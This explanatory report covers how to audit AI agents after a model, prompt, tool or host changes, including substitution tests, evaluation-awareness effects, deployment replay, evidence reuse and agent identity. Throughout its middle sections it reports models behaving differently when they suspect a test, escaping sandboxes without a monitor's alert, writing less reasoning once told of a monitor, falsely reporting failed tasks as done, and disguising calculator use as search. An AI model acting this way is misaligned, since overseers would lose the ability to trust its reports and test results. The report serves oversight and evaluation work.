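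The rank-based uniformity test, from June 2025, needs a trusted local copy of the model running with the same settings. For each prompt, the auditor gets one answer from the host and many from the local copy. The test scores each answer by how high its tokens appear in the local model's list of likely next tokens, then finds where the host's answer ranks among the local ones. If the models are the same, the ranks should spread evenly. With 200 prompts, about 20 of the host's answers should fall in each tenth of the ranking, and 60 in one tenth would be a clear warning of a difference.

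*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* reports that, for the same number of requests, its test has higher power than MMD to detect quantization, fine-tuning, hidden jailbreak prompts and full model replacement. The test also uses ordinary prompts, which a dishonest host can't easily recognize as an audit.

The newest test is designed for a host that sends only some requests to a cheaper model. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, start from the fact that honest hosts also differ in their settings, which shifts all of a host's answers together. A substitute model instead produces individual answers that the advertised model would find very unlikely. The test works in three steps:

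1. A local copy of the advertised model calculates how surprising each answer is compared with its own typical answers, in standard deviations.
2. The auditor chooses the temperature that brings these scores as close to zero overall as possible, which removes most of the effect of honest settings.
3. The auditor counts the answers that still score above 3 and flags the host if there are more than any of 16 to 19 acceptable configurations would usually produce.

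With 200 requests, the limit in step 3 was between five and eight answers. None of the 26 honest hosts had a false alarm rate above 6.9%. When a substitute answered 10% of requests, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings.

| Test | What it needs | Measured power | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | Several outputs per prompt from both versions | Below 20% for 8-bit copies of smaller models | At least two host requests per prompt |
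| Rank-based uniformity test | Weights and matching settings | Higher than MMD in its developers' tests | One host request and about 100 local answers per prompt |
| API-TAIL | Weights and a set of acceptable settings | At least 69% in 13 of 16 settings, with 10% of requests substituted | Under $0.16 and two to eight minutes on one GPU for 200 requests |

Mei and colleagues adapted two rival tests, MMD and the rank test, to accept the same range of honest settings, and both then had zero power against 10% substitution. This result covers only their adaptations and short answers, so the original tests may still be useful when the host's settings are known.

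### What black-box audits miss

API-TAIL had the most difficulty detecting the previous release of the same model, which is the substitute a deployer would most want to detect. When an outside company hosted the old release, API-TAIL's power with 200 requests was 33% on short answers and 69% on long ones. When the developer's own platform hosted it, power on long answers never exceeded 7%, even with 400 requests and a quarter of them substituted.

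Cai and colleagues found similar limits in older methods. They trained classifiers to distinguish a model from its 8-bit copy, using 10,000 answers from each, but accuracy stayed near 50%, no better than guessing. The same kind of classifier had reached about 98% when distinguishing unrelated models. Asking a model what it is worked no better. Models often gave their family name but rarely their size or precision, and one line in the system prompt could make them claim to be Llama.

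A dishonest host can also recognize common benchmark questions and send only those to the real model. Comparing token probabilities is a stronger check than comparing text alone, but in March 2025 several large providers, including Anthropic, did not return them. Cai and colleagues suggest using secure hardware that can certify which model ran, though this requires the host to cooperate.

Passing an audit is also limited evidence for a reliability record, because a host can run the advertised model with settings that cause more errors. API-TAIL treats 4-bit weights and repetition penalties as acceptable, though both increased errors in some of the tests described earlier. A host could introduce either and still pass the audit.

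### Differences that don't matter

A distribution test can also flag a harmless change. The new version might write "We're sorry about the lamp" where the old one wrote "Sorry to hear that", but give every customer the same refund as before. With enough samples, a sensitive test will detect even a tiny difference in wording.

Legitimate settings can also trigger these tests. When Mei and colleagues left repetition and presence penalties out of their acceptable settings, API-TAIL's false alarm rate for the model developer's own service rose to 27%. The full version, which allows for those penalties, still flagged one host in 79% to 99% of audits because the host added its own system prompt. The host had disclosed the prompt, so this wasn't fraud, but a customer would have good reason to retest an agent there.

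The shop can reduce irrelevant alarms by applying MMD only to the decision and the amount in each refund call, ignoring the wording of the message to the customer. An alarm would then mean that the agent is making different decisions, though not necessarily worse ones. To find out whether they are worse, someone still has to grade the cases and run the non-inferiority test.

### When the model recognizes a test

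Every method so far assumes that an agent behaves in a test as it does with real customers. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that in one of the institute's tests, a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), also noted this finding.

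A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave normally. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) argues that it is more useful to measure how much the suspicion changes what the model does. Anthropic's review linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. But cheema points out that Anthropic published little about whether test awareness made those choices better or worse.

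A small experiment shows how this could affect a comparison. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior.

| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
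| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |
| Apparent improvement | 23 points | 46 points |

A company that used the obvious test would have measured twice the improvement. The experiment took only a couple of days and covered one environment, and peralice calls it tentative. Even without the line, Fable 5.2 may have responded as though it were being tested, so the 23 points could also be too high.

Recognizing a test can also make an agent look worse. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety evaluations and in similar decisions during real use. All six succeeded less often in the evaluations, and the gap was largest for the models that most often misjudged what the evaluation was for. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the correct or incorrect purpose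 moved its success rate substantially in opposite directions.

If a test changed both versions' behavior equally, the effect would cancel out of a before-and-after comparison, but there is little reason to expect equal effects after a model update. Forkast reports that the evaluator Apollo Research found stated awareness of alignment tests in 43% of samples from a GPT-5.5 checkpoint and 16% from GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose the refund agent's new model gets 97% right in tests, where it checks every order history, and 94% right with customers. The shop could run all 3,600 cases and accept the new model at a 1-point margin. Running more cases would reduce chance variation but wouldn't correct a bias that affects every run.

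The shop should at least remove obvious clues, such as order numbers that begin with "TEST". It can also run both versions with and without a line announcing the test. If the line changes either version's results a lot, the shop has reason to distrust the comparison. A small change doesn't prove that the model wasn't already responding as if it were being tested.

Replaying real conversations is a more thorough solution. In *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI removes the old model's last response from a past conversation and has the new model write another. GPT-5.2 labeled 5.1% of these simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and nearly 100% of traditional evaluations.

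Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested how well replay predicts the rates of 20 kinds of misbehavior. In the 13 cases where the rate changed by at least half and an older method also covered the behavior, replay predicted the direction of change correctly 12 times and the older method seven times. But for GPT-5.4, replay was more accurate than assuming no change in only 11 of the 20 categories. Its worst error was on calculator hacking, in which the model uses a browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2.

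Agents are harder to replay because their tools would act on the real world during the replay. OpenAI had another model imitate the tools, using the original session, the files as they were at the time and a database of past tool responses. A model that tried to distinguish imitated sessions from real ones did little better than chance. The refund shop could use the same approach to avoid paying customers twice. However, replaying a single response doesn't show what a customer would have written next, and OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure behavior that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages.

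### Gradual rollout and live monitoring

In a gradual rollout, the new version handles a small random share of real requests while the old one handles the rest. Both versions serve the same kinds of customers in the same week, so a holiday rush affects both, and there is no artificial test for the model to recognize. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that control of advanced models should rely more on staged deployment, live data, incident handling and repeated authorization than on tests before release.

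A small company can't get precise estimates this way. The refund shop handles about 77 cases a week. If the new version gets 5% of them, it will take more than four years to handle 900. Even with an equal split, it would take about 23 weeks.

Large faults show up much sooner. Suppose the shop splits its cases equally between the old and new versions, and stops the rollout if the new version makes four or more mistakes in its first 38 cases. A version that is right 97% of the time has about a 3% chance of being stopped unnecessarily, while one that is wrong 20% of the time has a 96% chance of being caught. The shop should choose such a rule in advance, because someone who runs a new significance test every day will eventually get a false alarm.

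A rollout measures only the outcomes the company records, which is how OpenAI's A/B test missed GPT-4o's sycophancy. Some harm also appears only after the rollout ends. If customers take a month to dispute a wrong refusal, a one-week rollout will miss it. If both versions write to the same memory, the new version's mistakes can spread to the old one and make the two look more alike than they are.

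Live monitoring continues after every customer has the new version, but it works only if the monitor can detect the problem. In AISI's tests, models tried to escape simulated sandboxes while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% figure excludes the 64% of episodes in which Mythos refused to try, and the model ran without its usual safeguards. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

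Reading the agent's reasoning helps only if the reasoning stays informative. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told about a monitor. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, conclude that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they expected.

The refund shop is most likely to overlook overpayments, because customers usually complain only when they receive too little. A monitor based on complaints would therefore miss an agent that had started refunding too much. Staff need to keep checking a random sample of refunds, including those that nobody has questioned.

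## Deciding which evidence survives a change

After a change, the refund shop should repeat only the tests whose results the change could have affected. Its record supports four claims: that 97% of decisions are correct, that no payment exceeds $100, that a case costs about 20 cents to run, and that the agent treats the same request the same way each time. A new model could change any of these except the payment limit, which ordinary code enforces.

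### Carrying old results across a change

Cho and Gupta (2026), in *SCAFFOLD*, propose a rule for this, which they call evidence transport. A test result supports a claim only if certain premises hold. Suppose the agent refunded the right amount in 50 tests. This is evidence that it will do so tomorrow only if the order tool still returns the same kind of price, the refund policy is the same, and the graders knew the right amounts. If R(e, φ) is the set of premises that link result e to claim φ, the rule is:

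e counts for φ after the change if e supported φ before it and every premise in R(e, φ) still holds.

A passing result no longer counts if one of its premises is false. If a premise is unknown, the result is unresolved, and the shop has to treat it as missing evidence. Even after a change, someone still has to consider whether an old failure is a reason to withhold permission. Otherwise, an operator could get rid of bad results by changing the configuration.

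Cho and Gupta apply the rule to a refund procedure tested on amounts up to $100 in a region where no supervisor has to approve them. A customer then requests $150 in a region where a supervisor must approve refunds. The earlier check of the message format still counts if the payment service is the same. The test of amounts doesn't cover $150, and the finding that refunds need no approval is wrong in the new region. It is unclear whether the money will reach the customer, because payments may settle differently there.

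Their invoice example shows how much the rule can save. An agent's procedure for reconciling invoices has passed 12 checks, three each on access rights, reading documents, calculating tax and delivering the audit log. A new version of the tax library rounds differently, and nothing else changes. Only the three tax checks depend on rounding, so the other nine results remain valid. If each check costs k, repeating all of them costs 12k. Repeating only the tax checks costs 3k + h, a saving of 9k − h, where h covers both working out which premises still hold and any extra test of the whole process. With checks at $20 each, the company saves $80 if h is $100 and loses $70 if h is $250.

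Cho and Gupta also give two cases where reusing old results goes wrong. In one, a backup test confirms that a file exists and that its contents match a checksum, a number computed to detect corruption. After a database upgrade, both premises still hold, but the backup can't be restored. The old result still counts under the rule because nobody listed restoration as a premise. In the other, a procedure that only reads reports passes its tests and then runs, with its text unchanged, with permission to delete data. The old results on report format may still count, but the finding that it can do no damage is no longer valid.

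*SCAFFOLD* is a proposal, and Cho and Gupta ran no experiments. They acknowledge that software engineers have long had methods for choosing which tests to repeat, and that a good existing method might make the same choices. The proposal's weak point is its assumption that the list of premises is complete. They admit that their proof that old evidence remains usable depends mostly on this assumption.

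Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, proposes that companies list in advance which parts each piece of evidence depends on, and how strongly. A major change to a critical part invalidates the evidence, a minor one requires a retest, and the smallest, a "patch", requires human review. If the list is blank, anything larger than a patch triggers a retest, so leaving it blank doesn't save any work.

This scheme, also untested, relies too much on the size of a change. In Srivastava's hypothetical example of a refund agent, a patch to the system prompt affects none of the evidence. But one line about text length lowered Claude Code's score on an evaluation by 3%. Srivastava does recommend limiting the total number of small changes, because the scheme doesn't model how their effects add up.

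### Dependencies that are easy to miss

An agent's tools and memory can have a hidden dependency. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave six models a calendar, a task list and a mail client, then changed one detail of a tool without announcing it. In one test, the calendar's "attendees" field became "guests". Agents that had used the old version often kept writing "attendees", even when they were given the new definition. The calendar accepted the request, ignored the unknown field and created an event with no participants.

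Other changes reversed the meaning of a number, such as whether priority 1 is the highest or the lowest. When the documentation didn't explain the number, agents succeeded 100% of the time with up-to-date experience of the tool, 63% with no experience and 23% with outdated experience. Complete documentation helped, but agents with outdated experience still succeeded in only 26% to 49% of tasks, compared with 88% to 100% for agents with no experience. In 347 of 348 failures with complete documentation, the agent told the user that the task was done.

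If a company had tested the new tool with a fresh copy of its agent, the test would have passed. The company's list of premises could include both the tool and the memory and still omit the crucial premise that the memory describes the current tool.

Weights and harness can depend on each other in the same way. Liu and Han cite a study in which models fine-tuned on runs from one harness scored up to 29 points lower on another, while the original models' scores varied far less.

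People can also miss the change itself. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) followed a deployed agent whose performance changed when no release was recorded. Someone who applied the transport rule to the release history alone would have kept outdated evidence.

### Replaying old logs

Logs can settle part of the question without a new run. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, studied agents whose actions pass through a gate. A second model scores how risky each action is, and the gate uses the score to allow the action, end the run, or refuse the action and let the agent try again. To assess a stricter gate, they replay each recorded run up to the first point where the new gate would act differently. There are three possible results:

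- The new gate never acts differently, so the recorded outcome stands.
- The new gate ends the run. The log can't show what follows, so the company has to declare a value. It might count the task as failed and include only the harm done before the stop.
- The new gate refuses an action and the agent continues. The log doesn't contain what the agent would do next, so the company needs similar past cases, new runs from that point, or a best and worst case.

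Earlier evidence survives a change only under two assumptions. The first, invariance, is that nothing else changes, including the model, tools, users and serving software. A provider breaks this assumption if it updates the weights behind a fixed model name. The second is that the agent doesn't anticipate the change. When Zhao and colleagues announced a gate in the agent's prompt, the share of runs it stopped was 7 percentage points higher than when the gate was unannounced.

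The main test used 7,200 recorded runs of an agent in a sandbox, where "harm" meant breaking the sandbox's rules. It covered two gates that refuse risky actions and let the agent try again. A gate qualified for approval if, allowing for chance, harm occurred in at most 25% of runs and the agent completed at least 37% of tasks. The log alone couldn't settle the decision on either gate. For the stricter one, it showed only that harm would occur in somewhere between 10% and 45% of runs.

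Zhao and colleagues then restored saved copies of the sandbox and reran only the parts whose outcomes the log could not determine. For the stricter gate, 4,271 runs would have gone as before, and 387 of those involved harm. Another 23 runs had caused harm before a refusal at the last step, when no further action was possible. Of the runs that continued after a refusal, 730 involved harm. The predicted harm rate was therefore (387 + 23 + 730) / 7,200, or 15.8%, and a live test found 16.5%. For the looser gate, the prediction was 27.9% and the live result was 28.8%. The stricter gate passed and the looser one failed under both methods.

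The targeted reruns took half as many agent calls as a live test large enough to reach both decisions. That comparison excludes the work of collecting the log, which a company may already have. The reruns also need the saved sandbox copies, which the company probably doesn't have. Treating every refusal as the end of the run would have taken fewer calls, but it gave an estimate of just under 25% for the looser gate's harm, which would have led to that gate's approval.

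A log also has to record when harm happened. If it shows only that a run involved harm at some point, nobody can tell whether the new gate would have stopped the run in time. In one smaller test, a log with the timing was enough to show with 95% confidence that a gate kept harm below 6.4% of runs. Without the timing, the limit was 15.9%.

The evidence comes from two test environments and one family of models. In all four comparisons that used targeted reruns, live harm was 0.1 to 0.8 points higher than predicted. The error is small, but a company should allow for it when a decision is close.

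Replay is far less useful for a new model. When Zhao and colleagues gave a new model the recorded inputs, it reproduced none of 99 runs, so the log could not be used to judge the new model. Old runs can still serve as the baseline for a comparison. *AgentAssay* points out that only the new version then needs to be run, which halves the cost of new runs.

### Which changes affect which claims

The table below applies the evidence from earlier sections to four kinds of claim. "Usually kept" means the old result still holds after a spot check. "Retest", as Srivastava defines it, means the agent can keep its current freedom until a stated deadline for the new test but can't gain more. "Void" means the old result no longer supports the claim, so staff might have to approve every refund until there is new evidence.

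The safety column covers limits that depend on the agent's own decisions, such as rejecting invalid claims. A limit enforced in code needs a new test after a change to that code, the permissions it checks or the tool it guards.

| Change | Accuracy | Safety limits | Cost | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model weights | Void | Void | Void | Void |
| Fine-tune | Retest | Void | Retest | Retest |
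| System prompt | Retest | Retest | Retest | Retest |
| Harness | Retest | Void | Void | Usually kept |
| Tool | Retest | Retest | Retest | Retest |
| Wider permissions | Retest | Void | Usually kept | Usually kept |
| Weaker guardrail | Retest | Void | Usually kept | Usually kept |
| Precision, 16 to 8 bits | Usually kept | Retest | Usually kept | Usually kept |
| Precision, 16 to 4 bits | Retest | Retest | Retest | Retest |
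| Host or inference engine | Retest | Retest | Retest | Retest |
| Router, for cases that move to another model | Void | Void | Void | Void |
| Memory, after many new entries | Retest | Void | Retest | Retest |

New weights invalidate every reliability claim, because an update can break cases the old model got right, and the average score doesn't show which ones. Routing a case to another model also invalidates the claims for that case, unless the organization already has a record for that model on similar cases.

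Fine-tuning is rated as more damaging to safety evidence than to accuracy evidence. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) found in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* that training on agent tasks made models more likely to carry out harmful requests and less likely to refuse them. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), a Llama model trained on harmless examples of tool use leaked information in 15.5% of runs of a test scenario, up from 4.6%. Memory gets the same rating because agents that had accumulated memories of ordinary tasks also complied with more harmful requests.

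Memory can improve an agent's accuracy on some tasks and reduce it on others. *The Regression Tax* (2026) compared agents with and without libraries of skills in 18 setups. With the libraries, the agents solved 553 tasks they had failed without them, but failed 324 they had solved. Every library caused at least two of these new failures.

Cost is the hardest claim to predict when the harness changes. Liu and Han found that the most expensive of three harnesses cost less than 10% more than the cheapest with some models, but three to four times as much with another. Swapping harnesses changed about as many outcomes as rerunning the same one, which suggests that consistency usually carries over. Accuracy still needs a retest, because many of their comparisons could rule out only differences of more than 5 percentage points. A 5-point drop would take the refund agent from 30 mistakes per 1,000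 cases to 80. The safety mark reflects the model that acted too early about twice as often in one harness as in another, even though its success rate was nearly the same in both.

Changing the host can affect cost as well as accuracy. Pape and colleagues found that a DeepSeek model's answers to science questions were on average more than 9,000 tokens shorter in Ollama than in the reference engine. The marks for precision follow Jang and colleagues, who found no significant harm at 8 bits but sometimes many more wrong tool calls at 4 bits. Safety needs a retest even at 8 bits because their tests measured customer service, not refusals.

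The studies didn't measure how wider permissions or a weaker guardrail affect cost and consistency, so those marks are inferences from how permissions and guardrails work. A permission that gives the agent a new way to do its job, such as internet access, belongs in the tool row. Tightening a guardrail is usually safer than weakening it, though a tighter guardrail can block valid refunds. Removing access to information may be unsafe, because agents often go ahead without it.

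The table's rating for prompt edits is too severe for a corrected typo, and its rating for tool changes is too mild for one that alters the meaning of a field.

Only eight of the 48 cells are "usually kept", so most of the savings from a selective approach have to come from limits enforced in code or from types of case that the change doesn't affect.

A retest can also start with the cases most likely to have broken. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) puts similar tests into groups that mostly pass or mostly fail together. After a change to the prompt or model, it runs a few tests from each group, compares the logs with the old version's, and ranks the groups by how much their predicted risk of failure has risen. On software repair tasks, this found the damaged groups sooner than a random order did, whatever the testing budget. A low rank isn't proof that a group is unharmed, so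 the method is better for finding problems early than for deciding what to skip.

### Three changes to the refund agent

Suppose the shop decides that staff must handle every case above $80. In its log, 900 of the 1,000 cases were for $80 or less, and the agent got 880 of them right. The other 100 were larger, and it got 90 right. The results for the 900 smaller cases still apply because nothing about those cases changes. For the larger ones, the agent's part ends when the case goes to staff, so the shop has to supply its own figures for the staff's success rate and the cost of their time. If staff get 99 of the 100 right at a cost of $3 per case, the expected success rate is (880 + 99) / 1,000, or 97.9%, at an extra cost of $300 per 1,000 cases. The shop doesn't need to run the agent again, as long as the prompt doesn't mention the new rule and nothing else changes.

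Suppose the payment supplier changes the amount field from dollars to cents but keeps its name. For a $64 lamp, the agent should now send 6400. If it remembers earlier refunds, it may send 64, and the customer gets 64 cents. Every old result from a case that ended in a payment is void, but results about rejecting invalid claims can stand after a spot check. The $100 limit also needs a new test, even though nobody edited its code. If the code rejects any number above 100, it now blocks every refund of more than a dollar. The shop should test the whole process with a payment test account and a copy of the agent's live memory, because an agent with an empty memory might pass where the live one would fail.

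The last change, a new model, voids the success rate, the cost per case, the consistency and the agent's record of rejecting invalid claims. The spending limit still holds, and so do the tests of whether each tool returns the right data. The staff's judgments of the 1,000 cases also survive, because the correct decision depends on the shop's policy, not the model. The shop therefore has a test set with known answers and the old model's results for comparison, and has to pay only for the new model's runs.

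### The case for retesting everything

The best argument for the blunt rule of voiding the whole record after any change is that nobody can list the premises that a neural network's results depend on. In the tax example, an engineer can read the code and find what uses the rounding function, but a model's weights aren't divided into parts that can be traced this way. Sheng and Lu looked for warning signs that an update would break a particular answer, including how far the model's output probabilities and internal representations had moved. No sign worked best for every task and update, and combining several rarely beat the best single sign. They also had full access to the models, which customers of a closed model don't have.

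Inspecting the training data isn't enough either. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* also tested a model trained on data from which the researchers had filtered out the harmful actions. The model still leaked information in about 24% of runs, roughly the same as with the unfiltered data. A reviewer who found nothing harmful in the filtered data could easily have decided that the old safety results still applied.

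The other argument for a blunt rule is that it needs no list of premises. The people who write such a list often want to release the change, and every premise they add can mean another test. If they leave one out, the old result still looks valid. Cho and Gupta warn developers not to omit inconvenient dependencies, but their rule can't detect such omissions.

Full retesting can also be cheaper. If each of the shop's 1,000 cases can be run and graded automatically for 20 cents, a full rerun costs $200, which is less than a few hours of an engineer's time spent tracing dependencies. If staff have to grade the answers for another $3 each, skipping three-quarters of the cases saves $2,400, minus the cost of the review. Keeping the list of premises current also takes work. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes how hard it is to update safety arguments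 as a system changes, with too much incoming evidence and no common standards or tools for managing it.

The blunt rule works only if someone notices the change, so the shop would need regular reruns anyway. It also gives people a reason to put off useful fixes or avoid reporting small ones.

The shop should therefore apply the blunt rule to every claim that depends on the model whenever the weights change, including through fine-tuning or a router. It can be selective about ordinary software, where an engineer can trace the dependencies. It should list the premises before anyone proposes a change, and someone other than whoever wants the release should apply them. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) similarly recommends defining in advance what would trigger a new evaluation and when a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe)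 stops being valid.

The company should also repeat a few randomly chosen results from those it has decided to keep. In the invoice example, repeating one of the nine would cut the saving to 8k − h. If that check failed for a reason other than chance, the company would know that its list of premises was incomplete and that it had to repeat the other eight.

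## Version identifiers for whole agents

The shop can decide which old results still apply after a change only if it knows which configuration produced them. A record that lists only "refund agent, 97% correct" omits the agent's prompt, model and refund limit. A version identifier is a name or code that stands for one configuration. To be usable in a reliability record, it has to cover every part of the configuration that affects the agent's behavior and change whenever one of those parts changes. Someone other than the deployer also has to be able to check it, because a company that sells an agent has a reason to keep advertising a good record after switching to a cheaper model.

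### Hashes and other building blocks

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short code. SHA-256, a common one, produces 64 characters, and changing one letter of the file gives a completely different code. If the shop's system prompt gives the same code in June as it did in March, the prompt is the same. If the codes differ, the shop can't tell from them whether someone corrected a typo or raised the refund limit to $1,000.

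To get one code for the whole agent, the shop can list its parts and their versions in a machine-readable file called a manifest and hash that file. The format has to be fixed, or the same agent could get two codes. *Anumati* (2026), a proposal for recording which policies an agent has consented to, sorts the fields alphabetically before hashing them. The shop should also hash its prompt before the harness inserts the date, or the agent will get a new code every day.

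Hashes work only on files the shop has, so it needs other kinds of evidence too.

| Building block | What it establishes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the weights | The file is identical to the one tested | The software and settings that run it |
| Dated model name | The provider has promised not to change the model | Filters, routers and serving software, and any proof of the promise |
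| Backend fingerprint in an API response | If it changes, something in the provider's system changed | What changed, and anything the fingerprint doesn't track |
| Software bill of materials | Which software packages a product contains, according to its supplier | Prompts, settings and weights |
| AI bill of materials | Which models and datasets it contains, according to its supplier | Usually the live settings and memory |
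| Agent card | What the operator claims the agent can do | Whether the claims are true |
| Signed manifest | Who signed the list, and that nobody has altered it since | Whether the list was complete and true |
| Hardware attestation | Particular code is running unmodified on protected hardware | Whether that code works well, and anything that runs elsewhere |

Hardware attestation gives the strongest evidence of what is running. A protected area of the chip measures the code loaded into it and produces a proof that an outsider can check remotely. But Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, point out that the chip will run bad code exactly as it runs good code. If an attacker hijacks the refund agent with instructions hidden in a customer's message, every hash, signature and attestation still matches.

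An outsider can sometimes check a configuration without seeing it. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) describes a scheme in which an agent proves at startup that its code and configuration match a registered hash. The agent uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing the data behind it. The shop could therefore let an auditor confirm that the prompt was unchanged while keeping its fraud rules secret.

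### A manifest for the refund agent

The manifest below assumes that the shop runs its own harness and rents a model through an API.

| Part | What the manifest should contain | Can the shop fill it in? |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt and tool definitions | Hash of the text | Yes, except for text the provider adds |
| Harness | Version and hash of the code | Yes |
| Temperature and reasoning effort | The values sent with each request | Yes |
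| Order-lookup tool | Hash of the source code | Yes, if the shop wrote it |
| Payment tool | Hash of the source code | No, only of the supplier's public description |
| Refund limit and approval rules | Hash of the code | Yes |
| Memory | Hash of a snapshot and of the rule for adding entries | Yes |
| Weights | Hash of the file | No, only the model's name |
| Serving stack | Inference engine, precision and type of chip | No, at most a backend fingerprint |
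| Router and fallbacks | List of models and the rule for choosing one | Partly, from the names of the models that answered |
| Provider's filters | Version of each filter | No |

A shop that ran an open-weight model on its own servers could fill in almost every row. With a rented model, it should write "unknown" in the rows it can't complete, because a missing row could lead a reader to assume the part doesn't exist. It should also save the backend fingerprint and time of every response, so it knows which cases to question if the provider later announces a fault.

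The payment tool's row does not capture every change in how the tool behaves. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) proposes certificates that bind an agent to its model and tools. For a closed-source tool, the hash covers only the name, version and interface, so it would stay the same if the payment supplier switched from dollars to cents without changing any of these.

The same proposal deliberately leaves memory out of the hash, so an agent can learn a user's preferences without losing access to its tools. That makes sense for deciding what an agent may use, but it is a serious gap for a reliability record, because memories of ordinary tasks have made agents less accurate and less safe in some tests.

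The provider could fill most of the gaps without revealing secrets. It could keep a manifest of weights, serving software, filters and routing rules, hash it, and return the hash with every response. Customers would then know when something had changed, but not what. A large provider might use several configurations at once, so a customer could see many hashes in one day and would have to record results for each.

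### What existing standards identify

Otsuka and colleagues distinguish four levels of identity, which people often confuse.

| Level | What it identifies | Example for the refund agent | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Trained weights and their origin | The rented model | Until someone retrains it |
| Agent | Prompt, persona and permitted tools | The shop's setup | A session or task |
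| Workload | One running process | One of several copies serving customers this afternoon | Briefly |
| Delegated | Authority from a person or company | Permission to use the shop's payment account | As long as the permission |

The 97% applies to the model and agent levels together. Workload-level changes, such as restarting a process or renewing a login, don't affect it, yet standards are most mature at that level. Otsuka and colleagues evaluated ten standards, regulations and guidelines and rated only one as ready for production, the workload identity system WIMSE/SPIFFE. It proves that a trusted process is running but not which prompt or weights that process uses. None of the ten covers the whole life cycle, from issuing an identity to monitoring what the agent does with it.

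In a survey that Otsuka and colleagues cite, only 21.9% of organizations gave agents separate identities, while 45.6% ran agents on shared API keys. If two agents share a key, the payment service's log may not show which of them made a double payment.

The main agent protocols do little to identify versions of whole agents. In Agent2Agent (A2A), Google's protocol for communication between agents, each agent publishes a card with its address, skills, login requirements and version. The operator chooses the version number, and nobody has to check it. A signature on the card shows who published it, but not whether the agent still uses the same model. The Model Context Protocol deliberately doesn't cover identity.

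The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is still working out what an agent's identity should contain. In February 2026, the concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues) asked the public which metadata was essential and whether it should be fixed or vary by task. The paper doesn't define a version field. It drew more than 600 responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a conference session listed for November 10 that described the demonstration project as still planned. NIST has since used those responses in a post that urges developers to build on existing identity standards, and Booth (2026) continued the series in late October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.

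### Whether reputation survives a change

Researchers have also proposed identity systems that store an agent's reputation or test scores. These systems differ in what happens to that history when the agent's configuration changes.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) attaches an identifier to each instance, which is roughly one chat session. Even regenerating a response creates a new instance. A single instance is too narrow for a success rate, but its ID can also link to information about a wider group, such as incidents involving one dated version of GPT-4 or all versions. Whether reputation survives an update therefore depends on which group the record covers. Someone who wants to know whether GPT-4's developer handles incidents well might want the record for all versions, while the refund shop needs the record for the version it uses.

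Chan and colleagues call an ID verifiable if nobody can alter it in transit, forge its author or attach it to a different instance. The recipient still has to trust the author. If the shop published an old prompt as its current one, its ID could pass all three checks.

*TessIndex* (Goenka, Pathak and Asthana, 2026) gives each agent a permanent identifier. When the owner updates the agent's manifest, the new version gets its own hash, and the old versions stay available for audits. But TessIndex stores the agent's average success rate under the permanent identifier. If the refund agent got 970 of 1,000 cases right with its old model and 90 of 100 with a new one, an average over its whole history would be 96.4%, although the current agent is right only 90% of the time.

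Before registration, TessIndex tests an agent by having it perform a sample task on protected hardware, and owners have to renew their records at set intervals. However, Goenka and colleagues do not restrict how an agent works internally. If the owner replaced the model without updating the manifest, the change could go unnoticed until the next renewal unless the new model failed one of the checks on completed tasks.

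*AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also uses a permanent identifier, to which outside issuers attach signed credentials that expire. To confirm which model an agent runs, the issuer sends a fresh prompt and looks for that model's watermark, a detectable pattern in its text. The issuer also runs a benchmark and signs the score. In the paper's example, the credential lists the agent, the benchmark and a score of 0.785, but has no hash of the prompt or harness, so if the owner rewrites the prompt the next day, the old score remains valid until the credential expires.

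Before giving an agent a job, another agent can send it a short test, such as summarizing a text and calling two tools. Xu and colleagues use this test to check that the agent is online and can do the work. A cheaper model that could call the same tools would probably pass, even if it made three times as many mistakes on refunds.

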